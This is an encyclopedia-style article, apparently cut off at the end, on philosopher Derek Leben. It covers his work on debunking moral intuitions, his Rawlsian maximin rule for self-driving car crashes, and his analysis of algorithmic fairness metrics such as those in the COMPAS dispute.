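# Derek Leben: career, works and public views on AI ethics

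## Career and early work on moral judgment

Derek Leben is an American philosopher who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence. He is best known for his work on self-driving cars. In *Ethics for Robots* (2018), he argued that a machine that has to choose whom to endanger should follow a rule taken from the political philosopher John Rawls. In *AI Fairness* (2025), he turned to automated decisions about people. His earlier work was on the psychology of moral judgment, particularly whether learning where a moral belief comes from can give a person reason to drop it.

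Derek Leben earned a BA from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and an MA and PhD from Johns Hopkins University, according to the Plato's Cave guest profile *Derek Leben*. He finished the doctorate in 2012 and taught ethics at the University of Pittsburgh for ten years, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Meet Our New Faculty Members* (2022). He worked at the Johnstown campus, where he became an associate professor and chaired the philosophy department. The Karel Čapek Center for Values in Science and Technology listed him as chair in *Derek Leben* (2018), and he still held the position when he appeared on the Plato's Cave podcast in April 2021.

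In 2022 Leben moved to Carnegie Mellon's Tepper School of Business in Pittsburgh as Associate Teaching Professor of Ethics. The school still listed him at the associate rank in 2025, but by 2026 he had his current title, Teaching Professor of Business Ethics. He also founded a consulting group, Ethical Algorithms.

### When to distrust a moral intuition

The earliest paper on Leben's list at PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their publications, is "Cognitive Neuroscience and Moral Decision-making: Guide or Set Aside?" (2010). By then neuroscientists had good evidence for a network in the brain that appraises situations morally, but they disagreed about what to do with the discovery. Some thought people should find out which ethics their brains contain and live by it more fully, while others thought people should often set it aside. Both camps accepted much the same science, so more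 brain scans were unlikely to settle the matter. They lacked a principle for deciding when the product of a psychological process counts as evidence about right and wrong.

Leben's paper "When Psychology Undermines Beliefs" appeared online in 2012 and in print in 2014. It is about debunking arguments, which are arguments that a belief loses its support once we see what psychological process produced it. He took his model cases from the psychologists Joshua Greene and Paul Bloom. Greene had used such an argument against deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best results. Bloom had raised similar doubts about religious belief.

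A standard case from this literature helps in following the conditions. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a footbridge into its path. Most people believe that pushing him would be wrong. On Leben's account, which Byrd reprints in *Derek Leben's "When Psychology Undermines [Moral and Religious] Beliefs"*, psychology undermines a belief like this one when four things are true together:

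- The person's evidence for the belief is an intuition. Pushing the man simply seems wrong.
- A psychological mechanism explains the intuition. Greene's candidate is an emotional alarm that goes off when we picture harming someone with our own muscles.
- That mechanism is unreliable for the task of forming this belief.
- Any other evidence the person has for the belief rests on rationalization, meaning reasons that the person makes up afterwards to fit what they already felt.

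The philosophical case rests mostly on the claim that moral intuitions are unreliable, and Leben defends two ways of showing this. One is the argument from irrelevant factors. If people condemn pushing the man but accept dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch, their intuition depends on the use of muscular force, and it is hard to see why that should matter morally. The other is what he calls the redundancy argument. Arguments of this type usually hold that if we can fully explain why people have an intuition without supposing that it is true, they would have had it whether or not it was true, so having it is no evidence of its truth.

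Leben thought that psychology could take away a person's grounds for a moral or religious belief, but could not show the belief to be false. He also thought that a disreputable origin is not always enough to take away those grounds. In one of his examples, a detective decides to investigate a suspect because of a dream, and then solves the case. Dreams are a hopeless way to solve crimes, but the detective's belief is sound because he ends up with good evidence for it. The condition about rationalization is needed because of cases like this. A religious believer may have started from a gut feeling and still have a serious argument for the existence of God, and a follower of Kant may have one for the wrongness of pushing, so the debunker has to address those arguments as well.

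Nick Byrd, a cognitive scientist, thought the conditions applied well beyond morality and religion. He suggested that, once enough data existed, they could be applied to philosophical intuitions in general, such as those about personhood or consciousness. That would make the test more powerful but also riskier for a philosopher who uses it to debunk other people's intuitions, since their own moral theory must not rely on intuitions of the same kind. Leben's later choice of theory looks like an attempt to meet this requirement.

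He returned to the rationalization condition in *In defense of best-explanation debunking arguments in moral philosophy* (Hricko and Leben, 2018), written with Jonathon Hricko. The paper starts from a distinction drawn by the philosopher Shaun Nichols. "Process debunking" shows that a defective process generated the belief, which is roughly what Leben's earlier paper required. "Best-explanation debunking" targets the reasons a person gives for the belief. According to Hricko and Leben, the belief is in doubt if the best explanation of those reasons is that they are rationalizations. The last of Leben's four conditions thus became the center of the argument, and the debunker no longer has to prove that the underlying mechanism is unreliable.

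Hricko and Leben again use the example of Greene's attack on deontology, which they say people have misread as process debunking. Greene's remarks on punishment illustrate the reasoning. People feel strongly that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and natural selection plausibly gave them that feeling because punishment keeps others in line. Some philosophers have built theories on which wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not any good comes of it. Greene thinks it more likely that the feeling gave rise to these theories than that careful reasoning led the philosophers to an independent truth that happens to match it. Hricko and Leben generalize this pattern and argue that their version escapes the criticisms Nichols had made of a cruder one.

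The approach is still awkward, because evidence that somebody is rationalizing is about the person and bears only indirectly on the argument. People who look for reasons to support a feeling sometimes find good ones. When the argument is available, it seems better to check its premises than to speculate about why its author came up with it. Best-explanation debunking is probably most useful where checking premises has stalled, as it arguably has between deontologists and utilitarians (who hold that the right option is the one with the greatest total well-being). Even there, it gives only a fairly modest reason to be less confident in a view.

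### Testing what moral words imply

Leben also studied intuitions that philosophers use as data about the meaning of moral language. *Pushing the Intuitions behind Moral Internalism* (Leben and Wilckens 2013, printed in *Philosophical Psychology* in 2015) examines the claim that a person who judges an action to be wrong must have some motivation to avoid it. On this view, someone who sincerely believes that eating animals is wrong will feel at least some pull away from eating them. The paper concentrates on a strong version of internalism from the philosopher R. M. Hare, in which this link is part of the concept of a moral judgment, just as being unmarried is part of the concept of a bachelor.

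Leben and Wilckens explain that some philosophers use internalism, the view that moral judgments motivate by themselves, to dismiss the skeptic who asks "Why should I care about right and wrong?" These philosophers argue that anyone who makes moral judgments already cares, so the question makes no sense. Others combine internalism with David Hume's view that a belief alone never moves anyone to act. For example, believing that my car is black doesn't lead me to do anything unless I also want something. If both views are right, moral judgments are not ordinary beliefs about the world, and moral disagreement is quite different from disagreement about facts.

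The main support for internalism is that it seems right when we think about cases. Leben and Kristine Wilckens examined that intuition because experiments had begun to cast doubt on it. In *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* (2013), Strandberg and Björklund asked laypeople whether a woman named Anna, who has no motivation to give to the starving, could still think that she is morally required to give. In most versions of the story, the majority said she could, which internalism rules out.

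Later experiments suggest that the answer depends on how the question is worded. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* reports that 164 online participants read about Michael, a politician who once worked hard for the poor and has lost all motivation to help them. When asked whether Michael "believes" that he ought to help, 60% said yes, compared with 78% when asked whether he thinks so "at least on some level". The gap was far larger for a sandwich-shop worker who has stopped caring about honesty and lies about his overtime, with 17% saying yes to the first wording and 76% to the second. The paper proposes that "belief" has two senses. A thin belief is just information that a person accepts as true, and it need not motivate them. A thick belief also involves something like emotional endorsement. Internalism would then be true of thick moral beliefs and false of thin ones, and the two sides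 of the debate would have been using "belief" in different senses.

To check whether "at least on some level" simply invites people to say yes, the researchers tried the same wording on a politician who had never supported any help for the poor, and only 6% said yes. When they made it explicit that the lying worker knew of no good moral reason against honesty, agreement that he thinks he ought to be honest on some level fell to 55%, which is not statistically different from 50%. The gap with the other wording remained (16%), so the ambiguity looks real. But it is much less clear that ordinary people readily credit an unmotivated person with a moral belief, even a thin one. Either way, the results are a problem for the arguments that Leben and Wilckens describe, because an intuition that shifts this much with the choice of verb is weak support for a theory of what moral judgments are.

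Leben took the traditional side in another dispute of this kind. The principle "ought implies can" holds that people are morally obligated to do something only if they can do it. On a semantic reading, ability is part of what "ought" means, so "she ought to, but she can't" is a contradiction. On a pragmatic reading, people who say "ought" normally take ability for granted, but the context can cancel that assumption. Several experiments seemed to count against the semantic reading. Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and obligation in moral judgment*, ran eight of them and found that people still attributed obligations to those who could not fulfill them, regardless of the type of inability or how long it lasted.

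Leben replied to results like these in "In Defense of 'Ought Implies Can'" (2018), a chapter in *Oxford Studies in Experimental Philosophy*. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he argued that the two experimental papers he was answering had conflated separate questions. Suppose that Maria promises to drive a friend to the airport at noon, and her car breaks down at eleven. A participant who says that she ought to drive him may mean that she had the obligation at breakfast, when she could still have met it. Leben calls this temporal ambiguity. The participant may also mean the obligation Maria took on with her promise, rather than what she ought to do all things considered, including the state of her car. Neither meaning conflicts with the principle that "ought" implies "can".

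He then set out to test whether these confusions could account for the earlier findings. In *Does ought imply can?* (2017), Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa also criticized the design of Buckwalter and Turri's studies. They ran new studies with better questions and found that people do judge that obligation depends on ability. This makes it hard to treat the original results as a refutation, but it does not quite establish the semantic reading, since people could reason this way because of a strong conversational habit.

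Internalism and "ought implies can" are both claims about what a concept includes, a subject Leben addressed more generally in "Neoclassical Concepts" (2015). The paper defended a partial return to the classical theory, on which having a concept means grasping a definition. Few philosophers still think that most concepts have full definitions. As PhilPeople summarizes the paper, Leben argued that some concepts of events have necessary conditions, which involve basic elements such as CAUSE, STATE and MANNER. He proposed using grammar to detect them. English speakers can say both "Ann broke the vase" and "the vase broke", but they cannot rephrase "Ann hit the vase" as "the vase hit". Linguists often explain such patterns by what a verb's meaning includes, such as the change of state that is part of "break" but not "hit". Leben did not think that every concept has necessary conditions, and he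 proposed to identify those that do by checking whether their words follow regular patterns of this sort.

### From moral psychology to Rawls

The summary of *Ethics for Robots* on PhilPeople explicitly connects this research to robots. Leben holds there that human moral psychology evolved to solve the problem of how self-interested creatures can cooperate. He thinks engineers should work on that problem directly rather than build machines that imitate the psychology. This fits with his papers on debunking, because if our intuitions respond partly to irrelevant things such as muscular force, a machine that copies our intuitions will copy those responses too. However, someone could accept this evolutionary account and still deny that we can learn what is right from the purpose for which moral judgment evolved.

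Contractarianism is the view that moral rules are those which self-interested people would agree to under fair conditions. For example, if two fishermen share a lake, each does better by taking as many fish as possible, whatever the other does. But if both do so, the fish run out and both go hungry, so each would gain from a rule that limits the catch, provided the other keeps it too. Carnegie Mellon University describes Leben's research as approaching fairness and harm from within a contractarian theory.

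The words "under fair conditions" are essential. If one fisherman has savings and the other has none, the richer man can hold out until he gets most of the fish, and the resulting rule mostly reflects who was stronger. Rawls dealt with this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by imagining a bargaining situation he called the original position. The people choosing rules in it know general facts about how societies and human beings work, but a "veil of ignorance" hides their own wealth, talents, sex, race and plans in life. They still want to do as well as they can for themselves, but any of them could turn out to be the poor fisherman, so each has a selfish reason to care how the rule treats him.

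Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, nobody has to be kind or consult a moral intuition about the case at hand. This appeals to a philosopher with Leben's doubts, and to anyone who needs a procedure that a computer can carry out. Intuition still plays a part, because somebody has to decide what the veil should hide, and Rawls adjusted the set-up so that its results would agree with our most considered judgments about justice. People also disagree about which rule the bargainers would pick. Leben's answer is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person does best.

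In "A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles" (2017), Leben applied Rawls's original position to a single decision by a car that is about to hit someone. Rawls had designed it for choosing the basic institutions of a society, such as its constitution and economic system.

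## A rule for robots that must choose whom to endanger

Leben's proposal deals with crashes that a self-driving car can no longer avoid. If people step into the road too late for the car to stop, it may have to hit them or swerve into a wall and endanger its passenger. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) offered an alternative to the utilitarian answer. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each action. It then takes the action that a self-interested person would agree to in Rawls's original position, where nobody knows whether they will be the passenger or a pedestrian. Leben assumed, as Rawls did, that such a person would use maximin.

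### The calculation

In Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), the philosopher John Danaher breaks the procedure into steps. For each action, the car finds the lowest chance of survival that anyone would have. It then takes the action whose lowest chance is highest. If pᵢ(a) is person i's chance of survival under action a, the car picks the action that gives the largest value of

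min(p₁(a), p₂(a), …, pₙ(a)).

A utilitarian car that counts lives would use the sum p₁(a) + p₂(a) + … + pₙ(a) instead, which is the number of people it expects to survive. The two rules can disagree sharply, as in this invented case with one passenger and five pedestrians:

| Action | Passenger | Each pedestrian | Lowest chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.95 |
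| Go straight | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.24 |

A car following Maximin goes straight, because 0.25 is higher than 0.20. On average this kills between two and three more people than swerving, and the car would still go straight if there were fifty pedestrians in the road. Its choice also depends on small differences in the chances of survival. In Danaher's own example, four pedestrians have a 0.05 chance of surviving if the car hits them, and the passenger has a 0.01 chance of surviving if it hits the wall. A Maximin car protects the passenger, but it would protect the pedestrians if the two numbers were swapped, while a utilitarian car would swerve in both cases.

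Leben also needed a rule for ties, which Rawls had not supplied. In the 2017 paper, the car masks the tied values and compares the next lowest, choosing at random if no values are left. Suppose the passenger's chance of survival if the car swerves is 0.25, the same as the pedestrians' chance if it goes straight. Masking every 0.25 leaves the passenger's 0.99 for going straight and the pedestrians' 0.95 for swerving. The car goes straight because 0.99 is higher, and the danger to the five pedestrians no longer affects the decision.

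In *Ethics for Robots* (copyright 2019, published 2018), Leben gave up this rule after noticing that it cannot choose between payoffs of (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2), although the first is better for one person and worse for nobody. He replaced it with leximin, which ignores only one tied value for each action. In the car example, the remaining values include a pedestrian's 0.25 if the car goes straight but none below 0.95 if it swerves, so the car swerves.

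Leximin is an improvement, but it lets the number of people matter only in an exact tie. The car drives into five pedestrians if the passenger's chance of surviving a swerve is 0.24, but spares them if it is 0.25. No car could estimate anyone's chances that finely. Leben defends counting people in a tie by arguing that the suffering of many is worse than the equal suffering of one. It is hard to see why a difference of one percentage point should cancel that reason.

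### From cooperation to maximin

*Ethics for Robots* also tries to justify maximin, which the paper had mostly taken from Rawls. Leben starts from his view that morality evolved to solve problems of cooperation. He argues that moral theories are attempts to find the best solutions, that contractarianism succeeds and leads to maximin, and that machines should therefore apply maximin.

His evidence about evolution comes partly from computer tournaments. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a repeated game in which each player can cooperate or cheat. The winner, Tit-for-Tat, cooperated on its first move and then copied its opponent's previous move. Leben points out that common moral rules have the same form, since they forbid us to attack someone who has not attacked us but allow us to hit back at someone who has. He thinks this would be an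 unlikely coincidence if moral judgment had nothing to do with cooperation. He admits that the argument is not conclusive, because any two systems look alike if described loosely enough.

Even if Leben is right about where moral judgment came from, someone could ask why a machine should serve the same purpose. He answers that moral claims depend on the goal of cooperation, much as the claim that a patient ought to take antibiotics depends on her wanting to get rid of an infection. He accepts the uncomfortable consequence that a slave owner who could never lose his power would be acting wrongly but would have no practical reason to stop. Leben tells readers who doubt the link between ethics and cooperation to think of the book as "cooperation for robots" instead. But readers who do so have been given no reason to think that the car's choice is morally right.

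Leben then tests moral theories on simple games. In one, the two fishermen each score 2 if both limit their catch and 1 if neither does. If only one limits his catch, he scores 0 and the other scores 3. Self-interest leaves them with 1 each, and a successful theory has to get them to 2 each. Utilitarianism does so, because 4 is the largest total available. But Leben also considers a version in which one player gets 1,000 for cheating. Under utilitarianism, the other player should then accept 0, while maximin still gives them 2 each. In another game, two hunters can each catch a hare alone, but both would eat better if they hunted a stag together. Leben rejects natural rights libertarianism, which forbids violating rights but never requires helping anyone, because it gives the hunters no reason to cooperate.

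A utilitarian is unlikely to accept this test. A theory fails if it leaves one person worse off than if everybody cheated, no matter how much someone else gains, and utilitarians and their critics disagree about whether such a trade can be right. The example also needs scores that measure how much people gain, not just which outcomes they prefer. Leben acknowledges in a note that readers may object to this.

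### Would self-interested people choose it?

The most disputed step is from the original position to maximin. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1975 that someone who might turn out to be anyone should choose the option with the best average result. Leben illustrates the disagreement with six people who can either receive 10 units each or let one of them have 120 while the rest get nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 20 units instead of 10, so Harsanyi's bargainer takes it, but Rawls's does not. In the car example, a person with an equal chance of being any of the six has about an 83% chance of surviving if the car swerves and a 37% chance if it goes straight. It is not obvious why a self-interested person would choose to have the car go straight.

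Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller also started from contractarianism and used much the same reasoning about cars in 2017. They argued that if buyers could choose their own settings, many would have their cars prioritize the passengers, and others would do the same to avoid being taken advantage of. Everyone would then be less safe than if all cars minimized total harm. Since nobody knows what position they will be in during a future crash, Gogoll and Müller concluded that self-interested people should want the law to require harm minimization. Agreement among self-interested people can therefore support the utilitarian car just as well as Leben's.

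Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that we have reason to reject Leben's answer. His argument draws on the Archimedean property, a standard assumption about rational choice. Under this assumption, someone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer a gamble between A and C to the certainty of B, if the risk of C is small enough. People reason like this when they cross a street to buy a better coffee, despite the small risk of being hit by a car.

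A strict maximin chooser never takes such a gamble, because maximin counts any gamble that could end in C as being as bad as C. If a thousand pedestrians were standing in the road, someone with an equal chance of being anyone would have less than one chance in a thousand of being the passenger. Swerving would raise that person's chance of survival from about 0.25 to about 0.95, but maximin would still rule it out.

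Keeling raises a related doubt about what the bargainers are dividing up. Rawls's theory distributes primary goods, which people need whatever else they want. Survival is plausibly a primary good, but a probability of survival is less clearly one. If it is not, Leben's bargainers are choosing between gambles, which makes it harder for him to put aside the usual theory of how to gamble rationally.

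Leben commented on drafts of Keeling's paper. His chapter defending maximin in *Ethics for Robots* does not mention the paper, but his reply to Harsanyi there also applies to the Archimedean argument. Following Rawls, Leben uses a "thick" veil of ignorance that also hides how many people end up in each position. The bargainers know that someone will be the passenger, but not whether that is one person in six or nearly everyone. Because they cannot work out any odds, he thinks they will choose cautiously.

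Hiding the numbers blocks the calculation, but Leben has to explain why the veil should hide them when the car can count the pedestrians. He says the purpose is to make everyone's interests identical, so that they cooperate perfectly. But people with an equal chance of being anyone already have identical interests, even if they know all the numbers. Leximin also seems to need some of the information the thick veil hides, because it counts people when there is a tie.

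Leben also replies that maximin is better at producing cooperation, as in the game with the payoff of 1,000. Both players in that game prefer another available outcome to mutual cheating, but the passenger and the pedestrians have no such shared preference in the crash, and Leben treats such dilemmas as noncooperative. Maximin's success in the fishermen's game is therefore weak evidence about whom a car should hit. This is probably the weakest point in the book's argument, because crashes are where the car needs the rule.

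### Rules instead of human intuitions

Leben has a stronger case against machines that copy human judgments. He describes an experiment by April Bleske-Rechek and colleagues, who asked people whether they would save five lives by diverting a trolley onto one person. About 77% said they would if that person was a stranger, 52% if a cousin and 34% if a parent or sibling. A machine that learned from these answers would learn to favor relatives. Leben makes a similar complaint about MIT's online game Moral Machine, in which players choose whom a car should kill from characters such as doctors, criminals and homeless people. He would let a car consider age and size, because they affect a person's chance of surviving, but not occupation, race or religion. He discusses what ethics computers should be taught with the physicist Sean Carroll in *Derek Leben on Ethics for Robots and Artificial Intelligences*,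 an episode of the Mindscape podcast.

Many people will think a rule is wrong if it requires a car to drive into five pedestrians to spare one passenger. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben answered in the 2017 paper that this result should seem less strange to someone who really imagines not knowing who they will be, and that every moral rule has counterintuitive results if followed consistently. Both answers fit his earlier work on debunking. They give us a reason not to reject maximin just because it feels wrong, but utilitarians can also use the second answer to defend their own rule.

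Another common intuition is that harming people is worse than failing to help them. Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley problem, thought that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help. Leximin does not make this distinction, so a car following it would drive onto the sidewalk and kill one bystander to save two people in the road. Leben finds the distinction useful, but he does not think a theory can be based on it, since a theory that requires only that we leave each other alone fails in the stag hunt.

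### Putting numbers on harm

To apply the rule, a car needs to estimate the risk of harm to each person it might hurt, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leben models his "ethics engine" on a chess program, which lists the possible moves, scores each outcome and then picks one. The car would use records of past accidents to calculate each person's risk from the speed and angle of impact, the person's age and size, and how much protection they have.

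Survival is only a stand-in for health in general. For example, if a child and a 90-year-old are equally likely to survive a crash, the child still stands to lose many more years of life. Leben considers multiplying each person's chance of survival by the number of healthy years they have left. Someone with a 0.5 chance and 30 years would then score 15, and someone with a 0.8 chance and 5 years would score 4. He thinks the original position could justify this weighting, but he calls it "thin ice" for a follower of Rawls and expects public outrage.

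Other harms are harder to measure. Leben wants machines to protect people's opportunities as well as their health, and he suggests estimating how much a disability restricts someone by checking how many people with it take part in ordinary activities such as attending college or owning a home. He admits that these estimates would be crude. There is also no agreed way to weigh safety against freedom. Leben would apply maximin within a single person's life, so the machine would pick the action whose worst result for either safety or freedom is least bad, unless the person says they want something else. But this still requires deciding, for example, whether a broken leg is worse than a month of confinement, and people disagree about such comparisons.

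The book also replaces the 2017 paper's measure, each person's chance of survival, with how much each person gains or loses from their present state. Suppose one person has 90 units of health and five others have 5 each. One action leaves everybody with 30, and another leaves the healthy person with slightly more than before and everybody else with 10. Maximin favors the first action if it compares where people end up, but the second if it compares changes, because the second makes nobody worse off. Leben thinks it is wrong to make one person worse off to improve the lives of others. This is a reasonable view, but "the worst-off person" now means the one who loses most, who may be the healthiest person involved.

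### Cars, care and weapons

Engineers have often told Leben that cars will avoid these dilemmas. He agrees that they will be rare, but notes that the United States had around 30,000 fatal crashes a year when he was writing, so cars ten times safer than human drivers would still have about 3,000. The rule could also affect ordinary driving. Some navigation software treats obstacles as hills that the car steers around, and Leben proposes setting each hill's height according to the harm to the worst-off person in that collision. The car would then keep a little further from a cyclist than from a van, long before any crash was certain. He predicts that a utilitarian car would have fewer collisions in total and that one following his rule might have fewer fatal ones, and he suggests simulating millions of encounters to test this.

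Jesse Kirkpatrick objected in *Slate* that a car that minimizes harm would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, which punishes the careful rider and discourages helmets. The objection also applies to maximin. Leben answers that nobody would stop wearing a helmet because of this rule, since such events are rare and helmets are so useful in ordinary crashes. That seems right. He also denies that the car is punishing or targeting anyone, because its aim is to protect whoever is worst off. This is less convincing, since the careful rider can complain about bearing the risk whatever the car's aim is. Leben adds that leximin is fair by definition if people would choose it in the original position, but critics like Keeling and Harsanyi deny that they would.

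In medicine there is usually time to ask people what they want, and consent overrides the calculation. Leben discusses Mary Northern, a 72-year-old woman in Tennessee who had gangrene in both feet and refused amputation. Her doctors decided she was not competent to choose. A care robot that followed Leben's rule would explain the danger to her, and if she clearly refused, it would do nothing. It would operate only if she could not respond and no ambulance could arrive in time. In Byford (2018), *How to design a moral algorithm with Derek Leben*, an interview for the Machine Ethics podcast, he discusses whether robots should respect the consent of a person whose life is at risk.

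Leben argues that it is safest for a machine to respect what the patient says, because competence is very hard to judge, even for psychiatrists and courts. In an earlier chapter, however, he requires stricter checks on a person's understanding the more they stand to lose. By that standard, someone who is about to die because she does not believe she is ill should face the strictest check, but the care robot would hardly check her understanding.

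When a robot following leximin cannot ask the people in danger, and they would all lose equally, it saves two people rather than one and chooses at random if it can save only one of two. When the losses differ, it first saves the person who stands to lose most. The same rule supports giving scarce flu vaccine to the people whom the disease would hit hardest, even if the same doses would protect more people who are healthier from a milder illness.

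The book applies Leben's rule to weapons last, again comparing it with utilitarian and libertarian rules. In one of his examples, an attack drone that gave animals the same weight as people might strike a hospital with few patients rather than a hillside full of goats. Leben's rule would not allow this because he ranks human interests above those of animals. But the rule covers only how an armed robot should choose if somebody builds one, and he suspects that full automation is a bad idea in war.

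## Fairness in automated decisions

In 2020 Leben addressed software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or parole. Most of these programs are classifiers, which sort cases into categories such as high or low risk. The best-known dispute about them concerns COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending.

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared COMPAS risk scores in Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. As Fleisher recounts in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, the overall error rates for black and white defendants were similar. But among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to have had a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the better test was whether a given score corresponded to the same chance of rearrest in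 both groups.

Each side relied on a different fairness metric, a statistic compared between groups to judge whether a classifier treats them equally. In *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, Leben (2020) argued that choosing between metrics requires moral and political philosophy, because statistics cannot determine which one matters.

### How the metrics conflict

Leben's paper uses an invented tool that advises a parole board on 600 white and 200 black prisoners:

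| Label and outcome | White prisoners | Black prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffends | 270 | 90 |
| High risk, does not reoffend | 30 | 10 |
| Low risk, reoffends | 20 | 50 |
| Low risk, does not reoffend | 280 | 50 |

The main metrics give these results:

| Metric | What it compares | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of the group labeled high risk | 50% | 50% |
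| Positive predictive parity | Share of high-risk labels that are right | 90% | 90% |
| Negative predictive parity | Share of low-risk labels that are right | 93% | 50% |
| False positive parity | Share of peaceful prisoners labeled high risk | 10% | 17% |
| Equality of opportunity | Share of reoffenders labeled high risk | 93% | 64% |

The conflict arises because 48% of the white prisoners reoffend and 70% of the black prisoners do. The tool labels half of each group high-risk, and 90% of those labels are correct, so it correctly identifies 45% of each group as reoffenders. That is nearly all of the white reoffenders but less than two-thirds of the black ones. The tool also wrongly labels 5% of each group as high-risk. This affects a larger share of the black prisoners who do not reoffend, because they make up a smaller part of their group.

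More generally, let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of high-risk labels that are right, and t the share of reoffenders whom the tool identifies. The false positive rate is then

t × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p).

If a tool has the same positive predictive value and true positive rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups have to differ, unless it never wrongly labels anyone high risk. Leben cites proofs of such conflicts between fairness measures by Alexandra Chouldechova and by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues.

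### Matching metrics to moral principles

Leben treats rates of success and error as something to distribute between groups, and asks how different moral principles would distribute them.

If designers are mainly responsible for what they intend, the label matters most, because the tool's purpose is to produce it. The relevant metrics are then demographic parity and the two kinds of predictive parity. Northpointe's defense fits this view, as do police claims that their software merely sends them "where the crime is". Leben points out that this view treats all other errors as collateral damage. It also supports his parole tool less than he suggests, since a low-risk label is right for 93% of the white prisoners who get one but only 50% of the black prisoners who do.

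Under a principle of compensation, a classifier's fairness depends on whom it makes worse off. Aequitas, a toolkit for checking classifiers for bias, compares false positives when the decision is a punishment and false negatives when it is a benefit such as a loan. By this standard, the parole tool is unfair to peaceful black prisoners. Leben objects that the principle allows any amount of inequality in who benefits from mistakes, as dangerous prisoners do when the board releases them. It is also hard to say who is worse off, because releasing a dangerous prisoner harms the public.

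Libertarians give people shares in proportion to what they contributed. Leben suggests treating the existing frequency of the trait, 48% and 70% here, as each group's contribution. A classifier is then unfair only if its errors are more unequal than those frequencies. For false positives, the result depends on whether we measure inequality as a gap or a ratio. The gap of 7 percentage points is much smaller than the 22-point gap between the frequencies, but the ratio of 1.7 to 1 is larger than their ratio of 1.4 to 1. Leben describes the test as a comparison of gaps, but his formula compares proportions. The tool's rates of missed reoffenders, 7% and 36%, fail the test by either measure.

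One objection is that the original inequality may come from bad luck or oppression. Supporters of desert therefore count only what people are responsible for. They might let a tool consider prior convictions but not parents' education, even if it predicts crime well. A broader version compares everyone who actually has the trait, which leads to equality of opportunity.

Leben borrows an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a luxury hotel advertises to rich white people who are likely to visit and poorer black people who are not. The advertising satisfies demographic parity if equal shares of each group see it, but it leaves out the black customers who would have come. Leben objects to desert on the grounds that nobody can cleanly separate work from luck, since people owe even their capacity for hard work partly to their parents, teachers and genes.

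Utilitarians would put a value on every outcome and choose the tool with the highest total. Leben assigns 300 units to detaining someone who would have reoffended, −300 to releasing that person, −200 to detaining a peaceful prisoner and 100 to releasing one. He multiplies the values for peaceful black prisoners by 1.4, because jailing them continues a history of deprivation, and expects this to make treatment more equal.

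The extra weight is too small to do this with his numbers. Half of the 100 black prisoners labelled low-risk reoffend, so releasing all 100 scores 50 × (−300) + 50 × 140 = −8,000, while detaining them scores 50 × 300 + 50 × (−280) = 1,000. A board that knew only the labels should therefore detain every black prisoner but still release the 300 white prisoners labelled low-risk. The weight would have to be more than 2 to change this.

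Leben himself objects that we have no agreed way to compare one person's suffering with another's, and that assigning values for every group may be unrealistic. A utilitarian could instead run simulations to see which metric usually goes with the highest welfare, and adopt that metric as a rule of thumb.

Leben gives maximin surprisingly little attention, given that he defended it in *Ethics for Robots*. He groups it with utilitarianism because both start from people's welfare, and both have the same measurement problems. He does not rank the principles. He thinks anyone who asks whether a model is fair has to say which principle they mean, and a company should pick one and defend it consistently. He also presented these ideas in a lecture for Téluq, a university in Quebec. Its abstract, *Moral principles for Evaluating Fairness Metrics in AI*, adds that satisfying some metrics greatly reduces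 accuracy.

### Asking people what they prefer

One way to choose a principle is to ask people. Leben worked on a 2023 study, *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, in which Chen, Williams and colleagues asked 33 online workers to imagine an epidemic with a single cure in short supply. Six overlapping groups could get priority. Elderly and medically vulnerable people represented concern for the worst-off, caregivers and essential workers represented benefit to others, and military personnel and people who had followed health advice represented reward for past conduct.

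Each participant answered 20 questions. In each, they compared two plans for handing out the cure and saw how many people in each group would recover or die. A program used the answers to estimate how much the participant valued different outcomes, with the formula

w₁ min(x₁, c₁) + … + w₆ min(x₆, c₆).

Here x is the share of a group that has received the cure, w is how much the participant cares about that group, and c is the point at which the participant thinks the group has received enough.

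On average, participants put caregivers first when few people had received the cure. As more people received it, participants gave more weight to elderly people and those who had followed health advice. Individuals disagreed strongly. One favored plans that cured many elderly people, while another did not want to use scarce medicine on people with less life ahead of them. The sample was too small for statistical significance.

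The researchers conclude that moral preferences depend on the situation. People can keep the same principles across situations, since in the formula w and c stay the same while x changes. For example, someone who always waters the driest plant follows the same rule even when a different plant is driest.

The result still counts against judging an allocation at a single moment. Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks (2022) make the related argument in *Algorithmic fairness and the situated dynamics of justice* that we should evaluate the path a system puts a society on, not just whether it matches some ideal state.

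Leben had earlier criticized the idea of teaching machines to copy popular intuitions, and this paper stops short of endorsing it. The researchers want policymakers to understand people's preferences before designing a policy, but say they are not recommending crowdsourcing for high-stakes moral decisions.

### Comparing metrics by welfare

Another approach is to ask what a selection does for people's lives. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, used a family of formulas called alpha fairness. If uᵢ is person i's welfare, the best selection gives the largest value of

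(1/(1 − α)) × (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)).

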